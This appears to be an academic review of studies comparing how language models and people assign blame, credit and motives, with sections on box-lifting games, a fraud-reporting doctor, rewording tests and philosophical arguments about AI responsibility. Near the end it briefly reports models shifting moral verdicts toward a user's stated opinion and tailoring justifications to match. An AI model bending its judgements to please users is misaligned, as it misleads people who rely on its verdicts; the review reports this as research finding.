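Comparisons between people and language models may hide differences in the reasons for their judgments. In most stories the features that attract blame occur together, so a model can match people's average ratings, even with a correlation as high as GPT-3.5's 0.95, while its ratings depend on different features. For example, two spectators might agree that one player deserves most of the blame for a lost match, one because he played badly and the other because he hardly tried. They will agree as long as the players who don't try also play badly, but they will disagree about a weak player who tries hard.

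Someone who holds this view has to show both that the verdicts are similar and that the grounds differ. An early statement of it, by Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, did better on the grounds than on the verdicts. They took 206 stories from 24 papers in cognitive science. Of these, 144 asked whether someone caused an outcome and 62 asked whether a harmful act was permissible. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to each story, and experts labelled the stories with the factors that the original papers had studied, such as whether the harm was avoidable. For each factor, Nie and colleagues calculated a weight:

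weight = average rate of "yes" with one version of the factor − average rate of "yes" with the other

People and models gave different weight to the same factors, and models also differed from one another. People tend to name someone who broke a rule as the cause, rather than someone who only did something unusual. GPT-4 and an early Claude showed the same tendency, but ChatGPT strongly tended to name the person who did something unusual. People also tend to accept harm more readily as a side effect than as a means to an end, but no model showed a clear preference like this.

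However, the models' verdicts often differed from people's. Nie and colleagues sorted answers into yes, no and ambiguous, and GPT-4, the best model, agreed with people on only 43 per cent of the stories about causes and 42 per cent of those about permissibility. The stories also came from many different papers, so those with avoidable harm may have differed from the rest in other ways too. Later researchers designed their cases to separate the possible grounds from one another.

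### Lifting a box together

*Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength from 1 to 10, which is the most force they can exert, and an effort, which is the share of that force they exert. The pair lifts the box if their combined force is at least its weight.

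GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 read 55 such scenarios as text, with all the numbers given, and rated from 0 to 10 how much each contestant was to blame for a failure or deserved credit for a success. Xiang and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and swapped the order of the contestants to cancel out any effect of who came first. The human ratings came from an earlier experiment that presented the scenarios as pictures. In every scenario the two contestants were equal in strength, effort or force and differed in the other two, so it is possible to tell which of the three a rating follows.

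#### The formulas

Xiang and colleagues compared the ratings with seven formulas from research on people. Three of them use only what the contestant was like or did. When a lift fails, they assign blame in proportion to:

- force: 10 − F, so whoever exerted less force gets more blame
- strength: S, so the stronger contestant gets more blame
- effort: 1 − E, so whoever held back more gets more blame

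Three others are counterfactual, meaning that they depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They start from the chance that a contestant could have rescued the lift alone by trying harder:

P = (higher effort levels at which the lift would have succeeded) / (all higher effort levels)

For failed lifts, the counterfactual formulas raise one contestant's effort in steps of one percentage point and keep the partner's effort the same. One formula assigns contestant A blame in proportion to P(A), A's own chance of rescuing the lift. Another uses 1 − P(B), so A gets less blame if B could easily have rescued it. The third averages the two. The seventh formula, called the ensemble, averages this third one with the effort formula. For successful lifts, credit rises with force, strength or effort, and the counterfactual formulas test whether *less* effort would have made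 the lift fail.

Suppose A and B try to lift a box of weight 8. A has strength 5 and uses 60 per cent of it, while B has strength 10 and uses 30 per cent. Each exerts a force of 3, so their combined force of 6 is too little to lift the box. Counting effort in whole percentages, A had 40 higher levels available, but only 100 per cent would have supplied the missing force. B had 70 higher levels available, and any of the 51 levels from 50 to 100 per cent would have been enough.

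| Formula for blame | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 7 | 7 |
| Strength | 5 | 10 |
| Effort | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Own chance of rescuing the lift | 1/40 = 0.03 | 51/70 = 0.73 |
| 1 − partner's chance | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Average of the two chances | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Ensemble | 0.27 | 0.78 |

(Only the comparison within a row matters, because the rows use different scales.)

The force formula assigns A and B equal blame. The ensemble assigns B nearly three times as much blame as A, because B held back and because a moderate extra effort would have won the game. The second reason is close to the question about ability in the path model of blame, a question the force formula leaves out.

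#### What the ratings followed

When two contestants exerted equal force, all three language models gave them about the same blame or credit. People gave more blame to the stronger contestant, who had held back, and more credit to the weaker one, who had tried harder. When two contestants made equal effort, people treated them alike, but the models gave more blame to the weaker one after a failure and more credit to the stronger one after a success.

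The next table shows how each model's ratings correlate with the force formula, the ensemble and people's ratings. Some of the ensemble figures come from *Actual or counterfactual?*, a follow-up by the same team (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues).

| Model | Failure: force | Failure: ensemble | Failure: people | Success: force | Success: ensemble | Success: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | −0.11 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
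| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

People's ratings correlated with the ensemble at 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. Xiang and colleagues conclude that force is the best single account of the models' ratings, while effort combined with counterfactuals is the best account of people's.

For failures, the table supports the claim of different grounds well, but the models' blame ratings also had little in common with people's, so the verdicts mostly differed too. For successes, the verdicts were similar, but the correlations can't establish the grounds, because force and the ensemble fit almost equally well and all three models' ratings were closer to people's than to either formula. The best evidence that similar credit can rest on different grounds therefore comes from the successes with equal force, where people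 gave more credit for extra effort and the models did not.

The follow-up covered ten models, including four Llama models from Meta and two Qwen models from Alibaba. Force gave the best overall fit for all but GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models. Larger models generally assigned blame more like people did, though force usually remained the better fit. The smaller Qwen's blame ratings correlated with the force formula at −0.78, so it tended to put more blame on whoever had lifted more. It may have been rating how much each contestant contributed, regardless of the question.

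All ten models had to give a number immediately. Working out that B needed only 50 per cent effort takes a subtraction and a division, and a model that cannot write out these steps may instead use the force figure, which is already in the text. The study did not test models that reason before answering, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain with them.

#### Bonuses

In a second experiment, the models decided how large a bonus to give each contestant, from 0 to 10. The contestants had not known about the bonus, so they could not have tried harder to get it. GPT-4's bonuses correlated with force at 0.81 after failures and 0.95 after successes, and force also best fit the other two models' bonuses. The human answers came from *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, by Xiang, Landy and colleagues, and followed effort alone, with correlations of 0.98 and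 0.97.

So people seem to judge responsibility and reward by slightly different standards. What a contestant could have changed affects how much blame or credit people give them, but hardly affects their bonus. The models' ratings followed force for both questions.

Xiang and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them. People may value effort because it shows that someone wants to contribute and is likely to improve, which matters to anyone who will work with them again. Internet text may discuss results more than effort. The models may also be poor at reasoning about what could have happened, or may not treat it as relevant. Researchers could test the first explanation by telling a model that the contestants will keep working together and checking whether its ratings shift toward effort.

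### A doctor who reports fraud

Wu and Dreher looked for differences in grounds by asking about them directly. In their story, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Bauer either says nothing or tells the hospital's compliance department, an outside authority or a national newspaper. Raters first judged twelve possible motives, three each for duty, kindness, self-interest and hostility. One item for kindness was that Bauer "wanted to help others", and one for hostility was that Bauer "wanted to humiliate others". Raters then judged Bauer's character on sixteen traits, such as honest, kind and loyal.

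Two groups of people had answered the same questions in an earlier study. The first group, of 125, read that the fraud had just happened in their own team, and the second, of 742, read that they had heard about it some time later.

The models' character ratings generally followed the human pattern. Across the four versions, the correlation with people's averages was between 0.90 and 0.95 for the first group and between 0.75 and 0.94 for the second. Wu and Dreher warn against relying on these correlations, each of which is based on only four averages. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it gave nearly the same rating to the doctor who went to the newspaper (4.08 on the six-point scale) and the one who kept quiet (4.09), while people's ratings of the two differed by about 0.7 points.

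The motives matched less well. For the version that the first group read, the table shows how much higher each average was when Bauer reported the fraud to anyone than when Bauer stayed silent.

| Rating | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
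| Kindness | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

People and models agreed that a doctor who reports fraud has a better character and a stronger sense of duty. All five models also thought such a doctor was more eager to help others, but people did not. People saw more hostility in the doctor who reported, while the models' ratings of hostility changed little, rising in some cases and falling in others. Averaged over all versions, the models rated kindness 1.13 points higher than people did and hostility 1.07 points lower.

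People suspected hostility mostly when the report went to a newspaper. The first group's average hostility rating was 2.06 for silence, 1.98 for a report within the hospital and 3.68 for a leak to a newspaper. The second group's averages were similar, at 1.88, 2.13 and 3.74. GPT-4o's average rose only from 1.28 for the internal report to 1.76 for the leak, and DeepSeek's from 1.09 to 1.32. Gemini and Llama had higher averages for the leak, at 2.18 and 2.63, but these were still well below people's.

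People rated Bauer, the silent doctor, 3.24 for kindness, while GPT-4o gave 2.27 and gpt-oss 1.75. The wording may explain part of this gap, because "others" could mean patients and people who pay for insurance, or it could mean the colleague who would lose a career. People perhaps gave the higher rating because keeping quiet protects that colleague. If the models took "others" to mean the public, part of the gap comes from judging kindness toward different people.

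#### How motives relate to character

Wu and Dreher also tested whether raters who perceived more of a given motive rated character higher or lower. Among people, each extra point of perceived hostility was associated with a character rating about 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, controlling for the other motives and the version of the story. For most models, the change was between −0.07 and +0.01 points. The difference from people was statistically significant for every model except Gemini, which narrowly missed the threshold.

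Wu and Dreher themselves give reasons to treat this as weaker evidence than the averages. The models' ratings bunched at the ends of the scale, and when ratings of a motive barely vary, it is hard to estimate how they relate to anything else. Gemini, for example, gave the maximum on all three duty questions every time the doctor reported internally or to an authority. The result for GPT-4o was also fragile. When the model's sample was repeatedly cut to the size of the human one, the result was significant in only 59 per cent of draws. Each rater also scored motives and character in the same response, so the figures can't show that anyone judged the motive first and then used it to judge the character. An overall impression of Bauer's character may just as well have influenced the ratings of motive.

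Neither problem affects the main contrasts much. If a model merely gave higher ratings than people, its kindness ratings would, like theirs, stay the same between silence and reporting. The bigger limitation is that all these results come from a single story.

The models also gave nearly the same answers whichever version they read, with duty ratings that differed by less than 0.1 points. People in the second group rated duty 0.34 points lower than people in the first. The two human groups also differed in age and in how the researchers recruited them, so the way the story was told may not explain the gap.

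### Stated reasons and internal factors in newer studies

Models newer than GPT-4 and GPT-4o agree with people more often. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for a verdict on each of 500 short moral questions. For three of the five types of question, they also asked for a reason from a fixed list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 89 per cent of the questions, about as often as the human annotators agreed with each other.

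The reasons people and models gave differed most clearly for excuses. In one item, someone asks whether drivers are supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." The people and the models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three people who judged it called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, whereas every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38 per cent), while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 per cent of the time. People also cited broken promises more often than the models did.

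But people also disagreed with each other about reasons. When annotators picked moral principles to explain their verdicts on excuses, the overlap between two people was 0.27 on a scale where 1 means identical choices, and the overlap between a person and a model was 0.24. For everyday wrongdoing, the figures were 0.42 and 0.35. So a model's reasons matched a person's only slightly less than another person's did. There were only five annotators, all from a similar Central European background, and a wider group might have disagreed more. Machidon and colleagues also acknowledge that a reason chosen from a list may not be what produced the verdict.

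In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked inside the models, and their results count against a very deep difference between how models and people reach verdicts. They wrote stories that varied whether an agent acted on purpose, acted freely, could foresee the outcome, could have prevented it and had a duty to. They added rewritten Reddit posts and asked 32 models 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. The models agreed with people only partly, but larger models agreed more.

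The researchers then trained a simple classifier to detect each factor in a model's activations just before the model answered. Next, they shifted the activations in the direction that the classifier associated with, for example, more foresight, and checked whether the answer moved from "medium" blame to "high". For comparison, they also shifted the activations in random directions. The classifiers could detect some of the factors, and the targeted shifts changed the models' judgements in the direction that theories of human blame predict.

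This suggests that models use some of the same factors as people, but it is weaker evidence about how much weight they give each one. If a model gave the ability to prevent harm a tenth of the weight that people give it, shifting the activations could still move its answers in the right direction, but its answers about A and B would look much more like the force formula's than like people's. The two findings are consistent if models and people consider the same factors but weigh them differently.

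### Whether different weights are errors

Defenders of the models can accept that the weights differ but deny that this is a fault. The human baseline records how people judge, which may not be how they should judge. Nie and colleagues themselves doubt that models should always match people, because human moral intuitions have well-documented biases. People who judged their stories leaned toward approving of harmful acts that also saved the person acting. GPT-4 leaned toward approving of those that benefited only others, a difference few would want to remove through training.

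*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. Most moral problems involve more considerations than any one answer can cover, so two sound analyses may pick different ones. Zhu and Lazar asked leading models to list the points a good analysis of a dilemma should include, and compared the lists with ones written by philosophers. On 100 dilemmas, the models' lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. In a second comparison, with eleven models, more than twice as many points appeared only in the models' lists as appeared only in the philosophers' lists.

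Many of the extra points were about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar concede that some philosophers would not count these as moral considerations. Listing a consideration is also different from giving it weight in a verdict. GPT-4 might well have listed effort if asked what matters when a team fails to lift a box. The argument therefore shows that choosing different considerations can be reasonable, but each difference in how they are weighed still needs its own defence.

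For the box-lifting ratings, the defence works better for bonuses than for blame. People are often paid by what they produce, so a bonus based on force is not obviously unfair. Blame is harder to justify this way, because when two contestants try equally hard and fail, the force formula assigns more blame to the weaker one for a weakness that person couldn't help. In the worked example, A and B get equal blame, although A would have needed full strength to save the lift and B only half. Someone could still defend this as a judgement of causal responsibility, but the models were asked about blame.

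Wu and Dreher's story never says why Bauer acted, so neither people nor models could know. People's suspicion of hostility might be a prejudice against those who go to the press, and the models' more charitable reading could be an improvement, though it also goes beyond the text. For the doctor who went to the newspaper, four of the five models gave average ratings of 4.8 to 5.2 for kindness and 1.3 to 2.2 for hostility, in effect agreeing that Bauer wanted to help others and disagreeing that Bauer wanted to hurt anyone. People's averages were 2.8 and 3.7, much closer to the midpoint of 3.5. That may partly be because people disagreed with each other, but as a group they came closer to acknowledging that the story leaves Bauer's motive unclear.

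## The view that ratings do not show what a model attributes

Sceptics question whether a model's rating shows what the model attributes. Supporters of the two previous views assume that it does. When GPT-4o gives Dr Bauer a low score for hostility, they infer that the model attributes little hostility to Bauer, and they disagree about how closely the model's grounds resemble people's. Sceptics have two separate arguments against inferring attributions from ratings.

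The measurement argument is that a scale that works for people may measure something else in a model. The philosophical argument is that a model cannot hold anyone responsible, whatever its ratings, because it makes no commitments. Keshet, whose paper is the main source for the philosophical argument, gives the example of a thermometer that shows 22°C without understanding temperature. A better scale could answer the measurement argument but not the philosophical one, just as moving a thermometer away from a radiator makes it a better guide to the room's temperature without giving it any understanding of temperature.

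### Changing a few words

Psychologists call a scale valid when its scores vary with what it is supposed to measure. A rating of how unethical an act is should therefore change when the act changes. Schröder and colleagues tested this with 30 of the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used to calculate their correlation of 0.95. They wrote a second version of each scenario that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, in one case by changing a single letter.

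They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times, after reading some rated examples. The instructions told both people and models that strange wording was not an error. The table gives the average ratings for five of the scenarios before and after rewording.

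| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Found an expensive briefcase and looked for its owner → for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Closed the lift door on an elderly neighbour → on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
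| Set traps to kill stray cats → to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The other models fell in between, including Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments.

| Rater | Average change in points | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
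|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

The models' ratings of the reworded scenarios matched people's ratings of the original scenarios (correlations of 0.82 to 0.98) better than people's ratings of the reworded ones. Schröder and colleagues explain this by how models learn. A model can be expected to do well on text that resembles its training text, but two sentences that look almost the same can have opposite meanings. Centaur's extra training on human answers made almost no difference.

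The result is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the 0.95, but it has limits. Some of the new sentences are absurd, such as one about a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth. People's ratings of him averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 2.47, so they hardly agreed with one another. A model may also have read "shave" as a misprint for "shame", a sensible guess in most settings, though the instructions ruled it out. That explanation doesn't apply to the rightfully convicted prisoners. The evidence is weaker for Llama and Centaur. After Schröder and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, these models' ratings of the two versions were not reliably more alike than people's, although a second test, which compared regression lines, did distinguish the models from people.

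Models do respond to some small changes. When Almeida and colleagues repeated the hindsight experiments, changing the outcome shifted most models' ratings more than people's. Both results fit Schröder and colleagues' explanation, since books and news reports often describe drunk drivers who do or don't hit someone, but rarely describe campaigns to free the rightfully convicted. The four models Schröder and colleagues tested were fairly weak by current standards. A model that reasons before it answers would probably take the word "rightfully" into account, but that is a guess until someone tests one on the same pairs.

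### Three problems in testing moral competence

A model could pass every rewording test without satisfying the sceptic. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, published in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. They describe three problems in testing for competence.

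They call the first the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. The standard dilemmas and what philosophers and psychologists have written about them are all over the internet, so a good answer may be little more than a reproduction. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that tests designed for people check for human biases and errors, and that models need their own questions. These should be new to the model and make it hard to guess which answer the questioner wants. The roadmap also treats unstable answers as a warning sign. In one case it cites, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or wrote a short reply.

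Models matched people on experiments that were still unpublished, which plain copying can't explain. But copying a passage and weighing reasons are far apart, and familiar vignettes can't show where between them a model falls.

The second problem is moral multidimensionality, which means that many details can affect a moral judgement and that which ones matter depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference in either case. A competent judge responds to the details that matter and ignores the rest, so a test has to vary both kinds.

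*Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026), which Haas also worked on, tested the second half of this requirement. The study used 200 dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against it, in 48,000 simulated conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. The facts stayed the same while the presentation changed. Reversing the order of the two reasons changed the verdict in 13 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Putting them in two messages instead of one changed it in 10 to 24 per cent. Tennant and colleagues compare this to a calculator that gives 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3.

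The comparison is a little harsh, because the dilemmas were ones on which reasonable people disagree. When the reasons are almost evenly balanced, a small influence can reverse a verdict, probably in people as well. Irrelevant remarks, such as chat about the weather, also did not sway the models, though other distractions may. Zhu and Lazar, who are generally optimistic about models' moral reasoning, cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in fairly clear cases.

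The third problem, moral pluralism, is that moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, while the same few models serve users everywhere. This affects the human baseline, because people in the United States rated Schröder and colleagues' scenarios, and the annotators in Machidon and colleagues' study shared a Central European background. A model that disagrees with either group might agree with another group. Haas and colleagues suggest that solving this problem may take a worldwide effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

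May doubts that current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might. On this view, evidence could change the answer. Keshet's argument would rule out language models being responsible, however well they did on tests of moral competence.

### Why Keshet thinks models cannot be responsible

Keshet's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
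2. Making commitments requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to see one's actions as one's own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to see their actions as their own.
5. Therefore, language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The first premise explains why people blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend but not someone who injures a bystander during an epileptic seizure. Unlike the person having the seizure, the deceiver committed herself to a course of action, which she can defend or disown.

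The second premise uses "intentionality" in the philosophical sense of being *about* something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in her yard, her thought is about a dog, and she is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that gives a wrong reading is broken rather than mistaken, because the reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet calls the first kind of aboutness intrinsic and the second derived. A promise needs the intrinsic kind, since whoever makes it has to understand what would count as keeping it.

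According to the third premise, people act freely when they act for reasons and regard the action as theirs. Their choices don't have to be unpredictable. Randomness doesn't help meet either condition, so the randomness in how a model picks its words doesn't make it any freer.

The argument then depends mostly on its fourth premise. Keshet points out that training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not the sentence is true, and that a model trained on text learns words only through their relations to other words. Adding images or sound helps less than one might expect, because the text still tends to dominate. Keshet thinks reasoning modes don't help, because they produce more text by the same method, and when a system picks among several lines of reasoning, it uses likelihood, consistency or an outside score instead of recognising one as the better reason.

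Part of this description is out of date. Keshet writes that sampling plays no role in training, which is true of pretraining. But developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, something scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Patterns in human writing are therefore not the only thing that shapes a model's output, though this doesn't give the model intrinsic intentionality. Also, a full description of a brain as cells passing signals wouldn't mention commitments, and few people conclude that humans have none. Similarly, a description of how a model calculates the next word can't settle on its own whether the model has commitments.

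#### Functionalism and the intentional stance

Functionalists hold that a state inside a model is an intention if it functions as one. Keshet replies that producing the same outputs from the same inputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it.

The reply is right about behaviour, but functionalists usually also care about what happens between input and output. Yu, Kong and colleagues came closer to addressing this when they shifted a model's activations towards "more foresight" and obtained higher blame ratings. This suggests that something inside the model plays part of the role that a belief about foresight plays in a person. Keshet could accept this and still deny that it means anything *to the model*, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

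People take what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance when they ascribe beliefs and desires to a system in order to predict it. Keshet answers that this explains how observers anticipate a system but leaves open what the system is. People adopt the stance easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) recalls a classic film of moving triangles and circles, which viewers described as a story of pursuit, fear and escape. But Dennett's test is successful prediction, not how natural the description feels, and ascribing fear to a triangle predicts little beyond the film. Researchers can investigate whether ascribing a judgement to a model predicts what the model does next, but the question remains open.

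#### From being responsible to holding others responsible

Keshet concludes that models cannot *be* responsible. It doesn't follow that they cannot *hold others* responsible, which is the claim the sceptical view depends on. A four-year-old can blame her brother for breaking a toy long before her parents would hold her fully responsible for anything.

The argument also needs the premise that blaming someone is a commitment, which fits Malle and colleagues' requirement of warrant. Keshet comes closest to stating this premise when discussing models that produce moral arguments. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding. If that is correct, a model's blame rating of 6 is a statement about blame that nobody has asserted.

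This part of the argument is partly empirical. Keshet says that models cannot reconcile such statements, and anyone can test this by showing a model both of its answers. Tennant and colleagues' figures can be read either way. Verdicts that change with the order of the reasons look uncommitted, but in roughly four out of five cases they didn't change. Keshet would say that even a perfectly consistent model takes no stance, but that argument no longer depends on anything the model writes.

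### Models as stand-ins for human respondents

*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion through political philosophy and addresses the research in this field more directly. Dai distinguishes two ideas of agency. A mechanistic agent represents how things are, has some specification of how they should be, and acts to close the gap. A simple robot meets this definition, and a language model arguably does too. A volitional agent makes decisions in accordance with its own desires, and a language model does not qualify.

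Researchers who give models tests from moral psychology tend to assume the mechanistic idea without saying so. They treat moral decision-making as a mapping from questions to answers, so the same test seems to suit a person and a machine. Dai objects that psychologists' findings about human agents do not apply to a model just because it fits a definition of agency. The problem is obvious in some of the questions, such as one that begins by telling the model that its mother is terminally ill. Wu and Dreher rely on a similar pretence when they simulate raters.

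The objection is weaker against most of the blame vignettes, because they ask about strangers and do not require the model to have a life of its own. Researchers can assess a rating of the dosing assistant as an answer about her, whether a person or a model gives it.

Dai also considers whether a mechanistic agent could be responsible, using three conditions from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. The agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. Dai grants that a model might meet the first two conditions, but the third is more doubtful because a model may represent one action as better and still be unable to take it. Dai therefore recommends studying AI systems as the outcome of political processes, in which people with conflicting aims decide what to build. Keshet similarly leaves responsibility with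 designers, users and institutions.

### What a rating can be good for

A model's blame ratings could be useful even if Keshet is right about everything. People rely on a thermometer, which has no opinions, because its readings vary with the temperature. Suppose a hospital uses a model to review incidents, and the model rates the supplier as most to blame and then recommends billing it. The rating predicted the recommendation, and the supplier has to deal with the bill whether or not anything really held it responsible.

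Ratings and explanations can also influence the people who read them. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications for moral and other choices and guessed whether a person or a model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 per cent of the time. They did not prefer the human justifications overall, and in especially hard moral cases they agreed more with the models' justifications. They agreed less with a justification when they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

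The philosophical argument does little to weaken the case for studying the ratings, but it limits how researchers should describe them. They can safely write "the model rated the assistant 6 for blame", but whether the model blames the assistant is disputed. The measurement argument does more damage to existing results because it casts doubt on whether a rating would predict anything beyond the vignette that produced it. Better tests can answer this argument, but only for one scale and one model at a time.

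### What better measurement requires

A better test would start with new vignettes that resemble real problems more closely, preferably written after the model's training ended. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticize most tests for using ready-made scenarios that point out the morally relevant features, and for rarely checking whether a model notices when it needs more information. A better version of the dosing case would place the screen warning among routine details. It might also leave out whether the assistant saw the warning, in which case a good answer would ask.

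Researchers should also reword each vignette in two ways. The first makes a small change in wording that alters the meaning. For example, changing the dose the assistant enters from ten milligrams to 1,000 micrograms means the patient gets the one milligram her doctor prescribed. A model that still assigns blame for an overdose is reacting to the wording. The second rewording keeps the meaning, so the rating should stay the same. Researchers should compare the changes in rating points rather than standardized effect sizes, because a model's uniform answers inflate the latter.

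The format of a question can matter as much as its content. In Zhu and Lazar's results, Claude Opus 4.6's lists of considerations covered 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, but its open-ended analyses of the same dilemmas scored only 71 per cent. For Llama 3.2 3B, a far smaller model, the figures were 81 and 54. Writing an analysis requires a model to select and organise, so it may leave out points that it could have listed. But the lists hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones, since an 8B Llama scored higher on them than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A finding about blame is therefore more convincing if it appears in ratings, forced choices and free text.

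Researchers can also check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which does not require a human baseline. If a model puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, it should put honesty above obedience. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) centers on this property, called transitivity, and *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by similar structural conditions. For blame, the path model supplies several relations to test. For example, a model that rates the assistant as unable to foresee the overdose should also blame her less for it. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a model could be consistently wrong.

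Finally, a model's ratings of others can be a poor guide to its own answers, so the two need to be compared. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Banaji (2026) gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet problems that call for statistical reasoning, then asked them to judge the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way. In more than 5,000 trials, the models condemned others for reasoning they had used themselves, and did so to a greater extent than people do.

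### Where the three views disagree

Keshet's argument is compatible with any pattern of ratings, so no experiment on ratings can provide evidence for or against it. The measurement argument, however, implies predictions that differ from those of the other two views on four questions.

If models have absorbed human patterns of blame, replacing the pharmacy assistant with an AI system should change their ratings about as much as it changes people's. If models reach similar verdicts on different grounds, the change may be the same size but happen for different reasons. For example, a model's ratings might depend on what the system did, while people's depend on who could have stopped it. A sceptic about measurement expects the change to depend heavily on wording, such as whether the story mentions "an AI system" or "the software".

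The views also differ on whether a model judges itself by the standard it applies to others. On the first view, a model that learned from people should judge its own mistakes roughly as people judge those of other machines, unless it has learned people's habit of excusing themselves. On the second view, it might blame itself about as much as it would blame another system, but for different reasons. The sceptic expects its self-ratings to reflect what its developer trained it to write about itself, with little connection to its other ratings.

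The views also differ on whether a model's judgement guides its decisions, for instance about who should pay. The first view predicts that judgements and decisions will be related as they are in people. The second allows decisions to follow different considerations from people's, as the bonuses in the box-lifting game followed force instead of effort. The sceptic sees a rating and a decision as two separate pieces of text, and would not be surprised if they were inconsistent.

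A model that applies a stable pattern of judgement, whether a human pattern or its own, should give every user nearly the same verdict on the same facts. If it mainly produces the answer that suits the conversation, its verdict should change with the user. In Tennant and colleagues' simulations, verdicts moved towards the user's stated opinion by up to 6.5 per cent on average, and the models adjusted their justifications to match.

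## Whether the same harm is judged differently when a machine causes it

A model that has learned human patterns of blame should judge machines as people do. This is hard to test because people blame a machine more than, less than, or about as much as a person who does the same thing, depending on the story. A model's judgments can therefore match one human study and contradict another.

### Conflicting results in people

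Much of the evidence that people blame machines more harshly comes from stories about driving. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such studies and repeats them with language models. In the first, by Liu and Du, 325 people in China read about a car controlled jointly by a human driver and an automated system. Either the driver or the system caused a crash that killed a pedestrian. On a ten-point scale, average blame was 7.92 when the system caused the crash and 7.42 when the driver did. In the second, by Hidalgo and colleagues, Americans read about accidents that began with bad luck, such as a falling tree. They judged a driverless car's reaction to be more harmful, more intentional and less morally right than the same reaction by a human driver.

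The result can reverse when a person and a car share the driving and both make a mistake. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes research in which almost 5,000 people judged such cases and blamed the person more than the car.

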